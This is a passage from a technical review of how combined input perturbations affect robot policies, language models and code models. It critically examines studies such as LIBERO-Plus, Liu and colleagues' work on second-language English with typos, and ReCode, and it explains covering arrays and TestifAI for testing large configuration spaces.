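This may be true, but success rates can't establish it. Suppose a gripper can be up to 2 cm off and still grasp a bowl. A moved camera makes it miss by 1.2 cm, and noise in the image adds another 1.2 cm. The robot succeeds under either change alone but fails under both together, even if the two errors arise in separate parts of the network. Fei and colleagues' examples fit this explanation well. The researchers attribute failures under camera changes, lighting changes and noise all to misjudging where the target object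 is, and failures under a new starting pose partly to errors in the arm's final position.

Some of the interaction may also come from the scene rather than the network. Moving the camera can bring more of the wall or floor into view, so a new texture there covers more of the image.

To test the entanglement explanation, researchers would have to measure the network's features under each change alone and under both together, as Mason and colleagues did for one artificial neuron. Fei and colleagues report no such measurement for OpenVLA-OFT, so the cause of the shortfall has not been established, although the shortfall itself is well supported.

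### Why an earlier study found little compounding

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. They built Factor World, a simulated benchmark in which a tester can vary the lighting, textures, camera and other parts of the scene. They trained small policies to imitate demonstrations of three tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins, and opening a door. They then tested the policies on all 21 pairs of seven factors.

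Their measure compares each pair with the harder of its two factors:

(P₁₂ − min(P₁, P₂)) / min(P₁, P₂),

where P is a success rate. For 16 of the 21 pairs, the result was between −6% and 6%. Two other pairs, which combined distracting objects with new lighting or a new object texture, were easier than the harder factor alone. Xie and colleagues concluded that researchers can study and address the factors individually.

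They also tested RT-1, an early robot model from Google, on a real robot that picked up objects such as a drinks can. It succeeded in 52.8% of trials with a new table texture, 55.6% with the new texture and a new background, and 50.0% with the new texture and new distracting objects. These percentages fit 19, 20 and 18 successes in 36 trials, so each pair of changes differs from the texture alone by one success. The relative-product rule would predict about 51% and 46% for the two pairs. There are too few trials to distinguish that rule from the harder-shift rule.

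The simulated results are stronger evidence, and the choice of rule doesn't explain why they differ from Fei and colleagues' results. On Xie and colleagues' measure, the LIBERO-Plus pairs would score between −18% and −51%, all far from the range where most of the Factor World pairs fell.

The best explanation is probably the training data. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in 5 to 100 environments, each with its own random value for every factor. Training therefore already included many combinations of textures, lights and camera positions, and the tests only introduced new values. OpenVLA-OFT was trained on ordinary demonstrations of LIBERO's tasks, without the benchmark's added changes, so this kind of variation was new to it.

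The changes were also smaller in Factor World. Its camera positions varied by at most 7.5 cm in each direction, while LIBERO-Plus moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene or swung it around the scene by at least 15°. Small changes make the rules hard to tell apart. If a factor alone eliminates only 5% of a policy's successes, the relative-product rule predicts that adding it to a harder factor will eliminate another 5%, which is still inside the 6% band. In Factor World, with 100 training environments, each factor alone reduced success by less than 10 percentage points. In LIBERO-Plus, even the mildest change, a new background, eliminated about 12% of OpenVLA-OFT's successes.

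The tasks and models differ as well, so these two studies can't isolate the effect of training. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes, cameras and instructions. It succeeded 92.8% of the time under camera changes, compared with 55.6% for an otherwise similar version without this training. Repeating the 15 pairs with the fine-tuned policy would test whether varied training removes the shortfall.

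Another apparent disagreement does come from the rule used to combine the separate success rates. Sawada and Kasahara tested OpenVLA-OFT under six simultaneous changes, and at the middle severity its success rate was above the plain product of the six separate rates. With six changes and a clean success rate of 96.7%, the plain product is about 15% lower than the relative product, which Fei and colleagues use to calculate their gap. A result above the plain product can therefore still be below the relative product, which is a harmful interaction under their rule.

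### Choosing hard combinations

Pairs are a small part of the possible combinations, and Xiao and colleagues tested larger combinations on 12 models. They started with 270 unperturbed scenarios, divided equally among six capabilities: visual perception, understanding instructions, common sense, spatial reasoning, choosing actions, and combining several skills. On these scenarios, the average success rate was 22.3%, and the highest was 57.0%, for π0.5.

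Their perturbations affect what the model sees, where things are, or how the arm carries out its commands. They selected combinations as follows:

1. Take the two models with the best unperturbed scores, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, as reference models.
2. Test both on 18 scenarios with 268 different settings, one at a time, and rank the perturbations by the harm they do.
3. Choose the most harmful mixture of one, two and three of the categories (vision, space and control).
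4. Within each mixture, start with the mildest perturbation from each category and add the others one by one, from mild to severe.
5. Discard any combination under which both reference models always fail. From the rest, keep the one that harms both models most.

Step 5 uses the harmonic mean of the two models' losses, which is high only if both losses are large. Losses of 90% and 50% give 64%, while two losses of 70% give 70%. The method therefore searches for combinations that are as hard as possible without reducing both models' performance to zero. It doesn't account for how often a combination would occur.

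The first selected combination has two perturbations: random errors in the arm's movements and a changed starting position. The second has four: movement errors, a resized target object, a shifted image and a raised or lowered camera. The third has eight, including movement errors, partly hidden images and a new light direction.

Xiao and colleagues report an R-Score, which measures how much of its unperturbed performance a model keeps. They take the measure from an earlier paper, and their published numbers fit a simple ratio:

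R = 100 × success rate with the perturbations / success rate without them.

The next table gives R-Scores for four of the models, with the success rates they imply in brackets.

| Model | Unperturbed success | Two perturbations | Four perturbations | Eight perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.0% | 43.0 (24.5%) | 17.7 (10.1%) | 4.9 (2.8%) |
| X-VLA | 22.9% | 52.4 (12.0%) | 3.5 (0.8%) | 0.9 (0.2%) |
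| GR00T1.5 | 14.2% | 14.1 (2.0%) | 17.6 (2.5%) | 7.7 (1.1%) |
| DeepThinkVLA | 33.6% | 12.8 (4.3%) | 13.4 (4.5%) | 3.9 (1.3%) |

X-VLA has the highest R-Score under the first of the three combinations, π0.5 under the second and GR00T1.5 under the third. Xiao and colleagues conclude that testers need to consider several combinations together. That seems right, but whether the leading model changes depends on the measure. π0.5 has the highest success rate under all three combinations, and under the third it completes more than twice as many tasks as GR00T1.5. Someone choosing a robot policy would presumably prefer the one that completes more tasks.

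The ranking does change lower down, whichever measure is used. X-VLA has the second-highest success rate under the first combination but falls to about seventh under the second and ninth under the third. It seems to tolerate errors in movement much better than changes in visual input. Different combinations contain different perturbations, so the ranking can change without any interaction between them. Xiao and colleagues tested single perturbations only on the two reference models, so their results can't show how the other ten models' losses compare with those predicted from single perturbations.

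The average R-Score falls from 16.5 to 8.5 to 2.9 across the three combinations, as the number of categories rises from one to three and the number of perturbations rises from two to four to eight. Xiao and colleagues describe the loss as growing with the number of categories, but the added perturbations could also contribute, as could the choice of the hardest combination in each group. A fair test of adding categories would keep the number and severity of the perturbations fixed.

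They also fine-tuned π0.5 on scenarios with the four-perturbation combination and close variants of it. The model's robustness score on other scenarios rose by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points after fine-tuning on the larger LIBERO-Plus dataset, which applies changes separately. The LIBERO-Plus training data didn't include random movement errors or resized target objects, so this result doesn't establish that training on combinations works better than training on their parts. A fairer comparison would train one copy of π0.5 on the four perturbations separately and another on the same four together.

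### Every perturbation at once

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) test combined shifts most directly in *Colosseum V2*, a benchmark of 28 simulated tasks for robots with one or two arms. They change appearance, instructions, object sizes and starting positions one at a time, then apply every perturbation at once in an "All" condition. They call combinations the most challenging conditions a model may face.

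"All" can't be taken quite literally, because only one of the benchmark's four language conditions can apply in a given attempt: a paraphrase, an instruction for a different task, random words or no instruction. A paraphrase still tells the robot what to do. But if the condition removes the information needed to identify the task, as random words do, failure isn't evidence of poor robustness.

Some of the changes can also help the robot. Enlarging the object it handles often makes the task easier. For example, a bigger banana is easier to scoop up. A score measured with all the changes at once can therefore combine harmful and helpful effects.

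The models' success rates are low even without perturbations, which also limits how much such a test can reveal, because low rates have less room to fall (a floor effect). ACT, a small policy trained only on the benchmark's demonstrations, averaged 29.2% on one-arm tasks and 44.5% on two-arm tasks. The much larger π0.5 averaged 21.2% and 12.6%.

Morgan and colleagues compared simulation with a real robot, using ACT on five tasks. When success rates are divided by their unperturbed values, the simulated and real results differ by 12.3 percentage points on average. This is encouraging for single changes, but the real-robot test didn't combine them. Physical effects missing from the simulator, such as realistic friction, might matter more when several things change together.

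An all-at-once test is still a useful check on a claim of robustness, because it can reveal emergent failures and requires only one extra condition. In Sawada and Kasahara's matched trials, the share of starting situations with changed outcomes was highest for VLA-JEPA at the middle severity, at 34.5%.

Testing six perturbations separately and then all together can't identify which combination caused a failure, a limit Sawada and Kasahara acknowledge. Six perturbations form 57 groups of two or more: 15 pairs, 20 triples, 15 groups of four, six groups of five, and the full set. If a robot passes all six separate tests but fails the combined one, the failure might require all six perturbations, or a smaller group might be enough, and the seven results would be the same either way.

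Removing one perturbation at a time can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose a robot fails under six perturbations. It succeeds if the tester either restores the camera position or removes the image noise, but still fails if the tester removes any one of the other four. The failure then depends on both the camera and the noise, and a test with only those two would show whether they are sufficient. This method doesn't isolate the cause when two separate pairs are harmful. If camera and noise together cause failure, and lighting and starting pose together also do, removing any one perturbation leaves at least one of those pairs in place. The robot then fails all six follow-up tests, and the tester has to try smaller groups of perturbations.

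## Do combined changes to text and code harm language models more than single ones?

The robot policies in the last section largely ignored the words of their instructions, so rewording an instruction often made little difference, but a language model depends on the words it is given. People who write to chatbots make typing errors, skip punctuation and use English as a second language, often all in the same message.

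These changes alter the surface of a text but should leave its meaning intact. Here is one question with several of them, first separately and then three together:

| Change | Question |
|---|---|
| None | A shop sells pens in boxes of 12. How many pens are in 5 boxes? |
| Typing errors | A shop slels pens in boxws of 12. How many pens are in 5 boxes? |
| Synonym | A store sells pens in boxes of 12. How many pens are in 5 boxes? |
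| Second-language phrasing | Shop sell pens in boxes of 12. How many pen there are in 5 boxes? |
| No capitals or punctuation | a shop sells pens in boxes of 12 how many pens are in 5 boxes |
| Second-language phrasing, typing errors, no capitals or punctuation | shop slel pens in boxws of 12 how many pen there are in 5 boxes |

Layout changes, such as extra spaces and line breaks, are also common. A person can still work out that the answer is 60 in every row.

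### Second-language English with typing errors

The most direct evidence comes from an April 2026 experiment. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues gave models four versions of each question: standard American English, second-language English, and each of these with typing errors.

A program called Trans-EnV produced the second-language versions by imitating beginners whose first language was Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish. For example, it left out articles. Another program, MulTypo, inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped characters at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7.

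The models were ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small, older ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Three tasks had fixed answers: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text). The other three were open-ended: MT-Bench (conversation), IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) and AlpacaFarm (how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer).

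Liu and colleagues calculate the interaction as

δ = (drop from second-language English + drop from typing errors) − drop from both.

If δ is positive, the two changes together do less harm than the sum of their separate drops, and if it is negative, they do more. δ relies on the additive rule, so it has all of that rule's problems. The table gives MMLU accuracies at the highest error rate, averaged over the eight first languages, with predictions from two rules.

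| Model | Standard English | Second-language | Typing errors | Both | Additive | Relative product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 70.4% | 80.8% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 67.2% | 77.3% | 62.7% | 60.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 50.9% | 49.8% | 51.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2% | 48.6% | 50.1% | 42.2% | 29.5% | 35.1% |

Every model did worse with both changes than with either alone. Liu and colleagues call the interaction subadditive, meaning that δ is positive. But the first three models came within about half a point of the relative product, so their results are what one would expect if the two changes caused errors independently. (The paper's text gives ChatGPT-5.2 an average δ of 0.108 on MMLU, but the accuracies in its own figure give about zero.)

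LLaMA-3-8B is the exception, with a score far above both predictions. Liu and colleagues think that once one change has lowered a model's performance, the other can do little further harm. A mistake in LLaMA's clean score in standard English could also explain the result. That score is identical to Qwen's, and it drops by 10.5 points at the lowest rate of typing errors, where no other model loses more than 2. In second-language English, the same typing errors lower LLaMA's score by only about 1 point. A clean score that is ten points too high would make δ ten points too high, and LLaMA's average δ is only 11.2 points.

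On GSM8K, the average δ was very close to zero, but the models differed. At the highest error rate, the sum of the separate drops ranged from 24 to 41 points across models, while the combined drop ranged from 26 to 33. So at least one model did slightly worse than the additive rule predicts, and at least one did 8 or more points better. On HellaSwag, δ was small and positive for all four models.

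The combined drop also varied with the imitated first language. At the highest error rate, it was about 24 points on GSM8K for French and 36 or 37 for Arabic and Spanish.

The open-ended tasks gave less consistent results. These are the average values of δ:

| Model | MT-Bench (judge's score) | IFEval (percentage points) | AlpacaFarm (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | −0.208 | +8.4 | −5.1 |
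| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.149 | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.123 | +9.8 | −2.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | −0.028 | +0.4 | −1.1 |

On IFEval, second-language phrasing alone lowered DeepSeek's score by only 0.6 points, so a single-change test would have found almost no problem. With typing errors added, the score fell by an average of 6.3 points more than the sum of the separate drops. Perhaps the model can make sense of odd grammar only when the words are spelled correctly, which would be another case of losing a backup cue.

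However, these values are uncertain because the models' outputs were partly random. Each model's clean score on a task is used to calculate every δ for that model and task, so a clean score that was too high or too low by chance would shift them all in the same direction. The standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report across conditions wouldn't reflect this shift, but repeating the clean runs would be an easy way to check for it.

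### Other pairs of changes

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested many more pairs of changes in *Brittlebench*, but on only one model and one task. They applied two changes in turn to MMLU questions and gave the altered questions to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The benchmark's changes include typing errors, split or merged words, paraphrases, and quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

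Romanou and colleagues found that adding a second change usually did further harm, and some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that started at 70% and lost 45 points would do no better than guessing. The order of the changes also mattered. The results don't show how often two changes make each other's effects worse, because the researchers didn't compare each pair's effect with what the single changes would predict.

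Larger models were tested on only one kind of change at a time. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level change lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, both 2025 models. Romanou and colleagues also varied how many changes of the same kind a prompt contained. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, more typing errors meant lower accuracy, while extra spaces and blank lines did little harm.

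Some tests combine changes without measuring each one separately. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) swaps characters and deletes words in the same test condition, and its other two conditions use synonyms and paraphrases.

### How a typing error reaches the model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The tokeniser may keep "problem" as one token but split "porblem" into several short pieces that rarely occur together. The model then receives a different sequence of tokens for what a person sees as almost the same word.

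In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues studied three kinds of change: hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two adjacent letters, and adding filler words such as "um". They tested each kind separately, so their results can only suggest why changes might interact when combined.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. With errors in 10% of the words, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% for wrong-key typos and to 56.9% for swapped letters. Filler words left it at 84.0%. GPT-5.4 averaged 90.8% across four tasks with clean text, 81.5% with wrong-key typos and 85.8% with swapped letters. It lost more accuracy with high reasoning effort, but each task had only 100 questions, so the difference between the two modes may be chance.

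Zhu and colleagues propose that the unusual tokens do harm by carrying the wrong content and by drawing the model's attention. Attention is the calculation that decides how much each token influences the others. When 30% of the words had swapped letters, the damaged tokens received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B.

To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, they compared misspelled prompts with prompts padded to the same length. The result is weak because the comparison barely reproduced the effect it was meant to explain. Llama-3.1-8B solved 66.2% of 500 GSM8K problems with padding, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters. In the main experiment, the same model at the same error rate had scored only 51.8% with wrong keys and 42.0% with swapped letters.

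Better evidence comes from 4,160 records of questions that the models had answered correctly when clean. Questions whose words broke into more new pieces were more likely to be answered wrongly once altered, even after allowing for length. But breaking up words isn't enough to do harm. Errors that imitate a bad scan broke up more words than swapped letters did, yet Llama-3.3-70B still solved 91% of GSM8K problems with scanning errors, compared with 79% with swapped letters and 95% when clean. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pieces from scanning errors are more familiar to the model.

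The effect of errors in the text depends most on which words they change. When swapped characters changed a number in a GSM8K problem, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when the swaps left the numbers intact. In another test, errors in the relevant part of a problem lowered the score by 21 points, while errors in an irrelevant sentence lowered it by only 2.5.

The paper also reports a "super-additive" effect, but this is an interaction between two repairs for a single kind of error. The researchers ran models on misspelled problems and restored the clean attention pattern, the clean token content, or both. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring attention alone made accuracy worse, restoring content alone recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both recovered 71%.

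Under this mechanism, the combined effect of two sets of errors should roughly follow the relative product if the errors fall on different words at random and each does harm mainly when it hits something essential. That fits most of the MMLU results. The combined effect could be worse than this if one change removes a cue that would have helped the model recover from the other, as when second-language phrasing alters the grammar around a misspelled word. To test this, researchers would have to measure tokens and attention under each change alone and under both together.

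*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares prompts that contain typing errors with prompts whose text is unchanged but split into different tokens. Adding second-language phrasing to both would show whether that phrasing interacts only with visible spelling errors or also with changes in tokenization alone.

### Prompts that contain code

A programming prompt can be changed in more places, because it may include a function's name, some unfinished code and a docstring, which describes in plain language what the function should do. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) collected more than 30 changes in four families: docstrings, function names, code syntax and code format. A syntax change might replace one kind of loop with another that does the same thing, and a format change might add blank lines.

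Every prompt had five versions for each kind of change. A model passed a family of changes only if it wrote a correct program for every version of every change in that family. The table shows the results for CodeGen-16B-mono, the most accurate of the nine models tested, on the 164 HumanEval problems. The baseline is higher for syntax and format because those prompts already contain half of the solution.

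| Family | Unchanged prompts | Correct on every changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% |
| Syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% |
| Format | 54.9% | 35.4% |

These large drops are in how often a model solves every version of a problem, where each version has only one kind of change. The docstring family has ten kinds of change with up to five versions of each, so a model may have to solve 50 versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 50 only about 8% of the time. No prompt contained both a misspelled docstring and a renamed function, so ReCode can't show whether the two interact.

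The models are also very old. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) applied a similar test to somewhat newer ones. With changed docstrings, Magicoder-7B's worst-case success rate on Java problems was 45%, down from 65%, and a Qwen code model's was 29%, down from 57%. Each score again covers only one family of changes. The GPT-4o-mini experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, discussed earlier, did combine changes to coding prompts, but the instructions it added can alter the task.

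### Does the combined text still mean the same?

Changing one character in a text problem can change the right answer, whereas a corrupted photograph of a dog still shows a dog unless the damage is extreme. Two edits can also change the answer together when neither would alone. Suppose a problem mentions "a dozen (12) eggs". If a typing error turns 12 into 13, the word "dozen" still shows that the number should be 12. If another edit deletes "a dozen", the number 12 is still there. Both edits together leave "(13) eggs", which changes the right answer. A model that gives this new answer has read the text correctly, but the benchmark will count it as a failure.

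Researchers usually check whether each change preserves a prompt's meaning on its own. For ReCode, Wang and colleagues showed five annotators pairs of original and changed prompts, and most judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs. If three changes each had an independent 90% chance of preserving the meaning, all three together would preserve it only 73% of the time. That figure could be lower when each edit removes information that would have made up for the other, as in the egg example.

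Romanou and colleagues used a narrower criterion, which was that the original answer must still be correct and the text must still contain the information needed to find it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 examples of the four riskiest single changes and found only five failures, which gives the reported preservation rate of 99.8%. One failure came from splitting words in a phrase like "greater than". The reported rate is probably too high. Three human annotators labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it. Since GPT-5 almost never reported a failure, most of the other 6% were presumably examples that the annotators rejected and GPT-5 accepted.

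*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a tool released in October 2026, makes it easy to combine text changes. It provides 68 changes and applies one per call, so a tester combines them by passing each result to the next call. The order matters, as it does with images. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while joining them first gives "Helloworld".

Tran tested whether the changes preserved meaning by using Llama-3.3-70B, which made none of the edits, to judge 313 pairs of original and changed text. The judge accepted every pair with a layout change, 74% of those with word-level changes, and 15% of those with changes meant to alter the content. Since almost identical texts are easy to approve, Tran also measured edit distance, which is how much the characters changed.

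These rates come from only six original texts, and the judge can be wrong. In one published example, an edit changed the start of a question from "What is the capital of France" to "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the meaning as the same. The check covers only single edits, so it doesn't validate a chain of them.

Testers who combine edits therefore need to check the finished text. The annotators and judges in these studies saw the original beside the changed version, so they could use the original to fill in whatever the edits had removed. It would be safer to have people answer the fully edited question without seeing the original, and to keep the question only if they still reach the original answer.

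## How can a system be tested when there are too many combinations to run?

Testing all 1,296 configurations of four perturbations on 10,000 images takes almost 13 million model runs. If that is too many, a tester might run a small set of tests that covers every pair of levels, run only the simplest configurations and predict the rest, or search for the configurations that reduce the model's performance most.

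### Covering every pair of levels

A set of tests has full t-way coverage if, for any t of the perturbations, every combination of their levels appears in at least one test. Partial coverage is a fraction:

t-way coverage = (combinations of t levels that appear in the tests) / (all possible combinations of t levels)

A covering array is a table of tests with full t-way coverage. Here is one small enough to build by hand. Suppose blur, noise and glare are each either off (0) or on (1), which gives eight configurations. Write down the four combinations of blur and noise, then switch glare on whenever exactly one of the other two is on:

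| Test | Blur | Noise | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11, so four tests cover every pair. But no test has all three perturbations on.

Two perturbations with six levels each have 36 pairs of levels. Each test covers only one of these pairs, so full two-way coverage needs at least 36 tests. With four perturbations, 36 tests would be enough only if each pair of levels appeared exactly once for every two perturbations. This is equivalent to Euler's problem of the 36 officers, which mathematicians have proved impossible. The minimum is 37, which is the number of tests in this array. Each four-digit code is a configuration, so 0224 stands for (0, 2, 2, 4).

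| Level of the first perturbation | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0040, 0151, 0224, 0335, 0402, 0513 |
| 1 | 1015, 1104, 1250, 1341, 1423, 1532 |
| 2 | 2053, 2142, 2205, 2314, 2430, 2521 |
| 3 | 3034, 3125, 3243, 3352, 3411, 3500 |
| 4 | 4001, 4133, 4212, 4320, 4444, 4555 |
| 5 | 5022, 5110, 5231, 5303, 5455, 5545, 5554 |

The array is guaranteed to cover only two-way combinations of levels, but 33 of its 37 tests combine three or four perturbations. Together, the tests cover 148 of the 864 possible three-way combinations, or 17%.

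Covering every three-way combination of levels across the four perturbations takes 216 tests. The tester lists every combination of levels for the first three perturbations and sets the fourth level to the remainder when the sum of those three is divided by 6. Any three levels then determine the remaining one, so every three-way combination appears exactly once.

Covering pairs saves more tests as the number of perturbations grows. The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C have about 470 billion configurations, but fewer than 300 tests can cover every pair of levels. The smallest possible number is usually unknown, according to NIST, the US standards institute. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) applies a related measure to the driving conditions of autonomous vehicles and weights the possible values of each condition.

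### Pairwise tests of steering models

*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) used covering arrays to test three networks that steer a car from camera images. The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo, came from a public competition and are now very old.

The researchers used seven transformations (blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting), each with ten settings. They first applied the 70 settings one at a time to each of 19 road images, and kept a setting for an image only if it changed each network's steering by at most 0.1 (2.5 degrees). This left 16 to 50 settings per image, from which a program built a pairwise array of 33 to 126 tests.

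Every setting that passed this filter was nearly harmless on its own. When the array combined them, Chauffeur's steering changed by more than 0.1 in over half of the tests for seven of the 19 images, and Autumn's did so for six. Rambo stayed within the limit in every test for eight images. The failures therefore come from combining the settings, although some may be correct responses, since rotating or shifting a road can change the right steering angle.

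Chandrasekaran and colleagues also counted the tests in which the three networks' predictions differed by more than 0.1, to avoid assuming that the correct angle stays the same when an image is altered. This happened in 1,732 of 2,046 tests, or 85%. The count is misleading because the networks could already disagree on the original images. Their predictions differed by 0.21 on the one original image for which the paper reports them.

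The experiment also had no comparison with randomly chosen combinations, which might have found as many failures. A follow-up, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021), found that pairwise tests activated more of the networks' neurons than images from DeepTest, another test generator. It left the comparison with random testing for later work, and activating more neurons doesn't necessarily mean finding more failures.

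Some evidence comes from automated driving systems. NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which tests built from three-way arrays found every type of fault, while random and search-based testing didn't always do so.

An earlier comparison, *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), is less useful. It covered combinations of active neurons instead of combinations of perturbations. It reported that its method found far more failures than random testing, but the comparison excluded the 266 of 1,000 images on which random testing had already found failures.

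### Do most failures need only a few factors?

Pairwise testing is based on research into ordinary software, in which Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that failures in a variety of domains came from combinations of relatively few conditions. If no failure needs more than n conditions, testing every n-way combination is as effective as exhaustive testing. According to NIST, most failures involve only one or two parameters, and covering all four-way to six-way combinations gives very strong assurance. With only four perturbations, however, four-way coverage means running all 1,296 configurations, so it doesn't reduce the number of tests.

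Chandrasekaran and colleagues hypothesised that failures in neural networks are also caused by only a few factors, and they see their results as initial support. But each row of a pairwise array specifies a setting for every transformation, so one test can apply as many as seven at once. A failure might depend on two of them or on five. To find out how many, the researchers would have had to remove transformations from the failing tests until the failures disappeared.

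The finding may not apply to neural networks. A conventional program often fails when two settings together trigger a faulty line of code, regardless of the other settings. A neural network can also fail because several small losses add up. Suppose each severity level takes one point off a classifier's safety margin, and the classifier fails once it has lost 11 points. One perturbation takes off at most 5 points and two take off at most 10, so the classifier passes every test with one or two perturbations. But it fails in 575 of the 1,296 configurations, or 44%.

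The pairwise array above would still expose this weakness because most of its tests contain many factors, and performance drops by at least 11 points in 13 of the 37. So a pairwise array may be a good way to find failures in neural networks even if the usual justification for it, that failures need few factors, is wrong.

Testers can also use coverage to compare test data with training data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it had, and its region on a map of image features learned by another network. An image was "not covered" if any two of its attribute values never appeared together in the training data.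 When the digits were rotated by 45°, accuracy was 49% on covered images and 18% on the others.

Cody and colleagues present this as a rebuttal of researchers who had claimed that coverage isn't correlated with errors on natural inputs. It does show that a correlation can exist, but the correlation disappeared when they left out the map region, because ink and loops hardly change when a digit rotates. How informative coverage is therefore depends on which attributes the tester chooses.

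### Predicting combinations from simpler tests

TestifAI takes the opposite approach to a covering array. It runs all of the simplest configurations and none of the complicated ones:

1. The tester chooses the perturbations and their levels.
2. The program runs every configuration with at most two active perturbations. With four perturbations, that is 1 + 20 + 150 = 171 of 1,296.
3. It runs each configuration on batches of 100 inputs and stops early when the accuracy has settled. The rule is that recent batch accuracies must differ by less than 0.005.
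4. It records every answer as a training example, made up of the severity levels and whether the model was right.
5. It trains a random forest on these examples. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether blur is above 2.
6. The forest predicts the accuracy of every untested configuration. The tester can then ask for the average over a region, such as all configurations with blur above 2 and noise at most 1.

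As published, the rule stops testing when the accuracies of two batches of 100 inputs differ by less than 0.005. Accuracy on 100 inputs is always a whole percentage, so the two batches must have exactly the same accuracy. That happens often when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, and rarely in between. If the program compares running averages instead, it will stop sooner.

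Arif and colleagues tested TestifAI on five small models:

| Model | Task | Inputs | Clean accuracy | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 10,000 | 94.7% | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
| YOLOv11 | Objects in driving images | 1,000 | 82.2% | translation, scale, contrast, brightness |
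| CNN-SE | German traffic signs | 12,630 | 97.6% | darkening, codec error, Gaussian blur, exposure |
| RoBERTa | Whether two questions mean the same | 1,000 | 91.2% | synonyms, typing errors, contractions, punctuation |

The researchers also ran every configuration to compare TestifAI's predictions with the real accuracies. They report an aggregate error below 7% and 60–80% fewer model runs. They measured the reduction in runs using only the first three perturbations for each model. In those experiments, TestifAI runs 91 of 216 configurations, which is a 58% reduction before early stopping. Early stopping raised the reduction to between 62% and 83% for four of the models and made no difference for RoBERTa. With four perturbations, skipping the complicated configurations would cut runs by 87% even without early stopping.

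The prediction errors are largest when all three perturbations are at level 3 or higher, which is where a tester would most want a good prediction. There, the predicted average accuracy was off by as much as 0.109 for at least one model, so a true accuracy of 60% could be predicted as 49% or 71%. Because this average covers 27 configurations, the errors for individual configurations may be larger.

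Arif and colleagues also report that over 90% of the predictions for single configurations were within 0.1 of the true value. That figure includes the 91 configurations the forest trained on, where large errors are unlikely. If all the large errors fell on the other 125, up to 17% of those predictions could have been off by more than 0.1.

The forest probably has trouble with severe combinations because each tree predicts by averaging the training examples it sorts into the same group, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one measured with one or two perturbations. If three perturbations together do more harm than any pair, the forest must overestimate the model's accuracy. The chosen settings also remove most of the benefit of having many trees. Each of the 100 trees trains on all of the data and can consider every perturbation each time it splits the data, so the trees should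 be almost identical.

Another problem with the reported accuracy of the predictions is that the researchers tuned the forest's settings on real results with three active perturbations, which a user of TestifAI wouldn't have. An obvious comparison would be the relative-product rule, which can predict accuracies lower than any that were measured and needs only 21 tests for four perturbations.

Arif and colleagues compared their choice of training tests with a random selection of the same size from the whole space. Training on the simplest configurations first gave lower errors. But they scored each forest on the configurations left out of its training set, so the two forests were scored on different test sets.

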